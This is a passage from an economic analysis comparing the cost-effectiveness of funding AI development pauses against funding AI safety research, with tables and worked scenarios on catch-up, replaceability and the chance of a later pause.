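| Delay | 10 | 44% | 22.7 | 25.3 |
| Research that others mostly wouldn't do in time | 15 | 90% | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Research that others are more likely to do in time | 15 | 60% | 25.0 | 27.8 |

Funding research is better than funding delay only if more than 66 percent of the research would not otherwise be done by the deadline. A funder who backs neglected problems might therefore be right to prefer research, while one who pays for work that several laboratories have already started would do better to fund delay.

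Obsolescence raises every figure in the last column by the same proportion, leaving the ranking unchanged, only if both sets of findings go out of date at the same rate. That may not be true of findings made during a late pause.

The 44 percent is at least as uncertain as the figures for replaceability. If the pause starts a year into takeoff, about 78 percent of it survives and a year of delay costs $12.9 billion, which is cheaper than either kind of research. If an early pause has an even chance of collapsing after six months, and supporters pay the full cost in advance, the average delay falls to 3.8 months and the cost of a year rises to $31.6 billion, which is more expensive than both kinds of research.

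What researchers do during the pause matters even more. The 44 percent figure is based on researchers working at their usual rate. In Gan's model, if developers move all the idle computing power to safety, a 12-month pause leaves 1.65 extra units of safety knowledge after catch-up, as much as 1.6 years of normal research produces. If the pause still costs $10 billion, that is only $6.3 billion per year's worth of research. Counting only the surviving months of delay would miss most of this benefit, but the benefit depends on Gan's unmeasured assumption about how productive the extra safety research would be.

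### When the corrected price misleads

Delay and faster research multiply each other, so buying one makes the other more valuable. The option with the lower price per year is therefore not always the only one worth buying. At the prices in the table, research at $16.7 billion is initially a better purchase than delay at $22.7 billion. Once research is running 36 percent faster, each surviving year of delay produces 1.36 years' worth of work, which lowers the price of delay to $16.7 billion as well. From then on, it makes sense to buy some of both. That point comes sooner if speeding up research becomes more expensive as the field grows.

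The better choice also depends on how late safety research will be. Suppose it will finish two years late and a funder has $40 billion. Spending the money on the less replaceable research adds 2.4 years' worth of work, which is enough to close the gap, while spending it on delay adds less than 1.8 years. With $30 billion, neither option alone is enough, and in the simple deadline model the money achieves nothing. If the missing two years are serial research, only delay can close the gap, whatever it costs.

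Small gains are more useful than this suggests, because in practice nobody knows how large the gap is, and a small gain might be enough to close it. If the gap is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years, each extra year raises the chance of finishing in time by ten percentage points.

Two pauses with the same average surviving share can differ in how useful they are to safety research. One two-year pause might always lose half its length to catch-up, while another has an even chance of surviving in full or collapsing at once. Both leave one year of delay on average. If safety research needs one more year, the first pause is always long enough, and the second is long enough only half the time. If it needs two more years, the second pause is the better choice because it still has an even chance of being long enough, while the first never is.

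A pause can also make a later one more or less likely. Carlsmith worries that badly judged restraint could cause backlash or political polarisation without making anyone safer. But a failed attempt might give people experience or keep them interested in the idea. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961, but a partial test ban followed two years later, and some of the policies that narrowly lost in the referendums Freitas-Groff studied eventually passed. These cases don't show that the failures helped, since the later successes might have happened anyway.

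Even a modest effect of this kind could change the ranking. Suppose a $10 billion pause leaves 0.44 years of delay and also changes the chance of securing a later two-year delay by ten percentage points. That change adds or subtracts 0.2 years on average. If the first pause makes the second less likely, its total value falls to 0.24 years and each surviving year costs about $42 billion, far more than either kind of research in the table. If it makes the second more likely, the total rises to 0.64 years and the cost per surviving year falls to about $16 billion, less than either kind of research.
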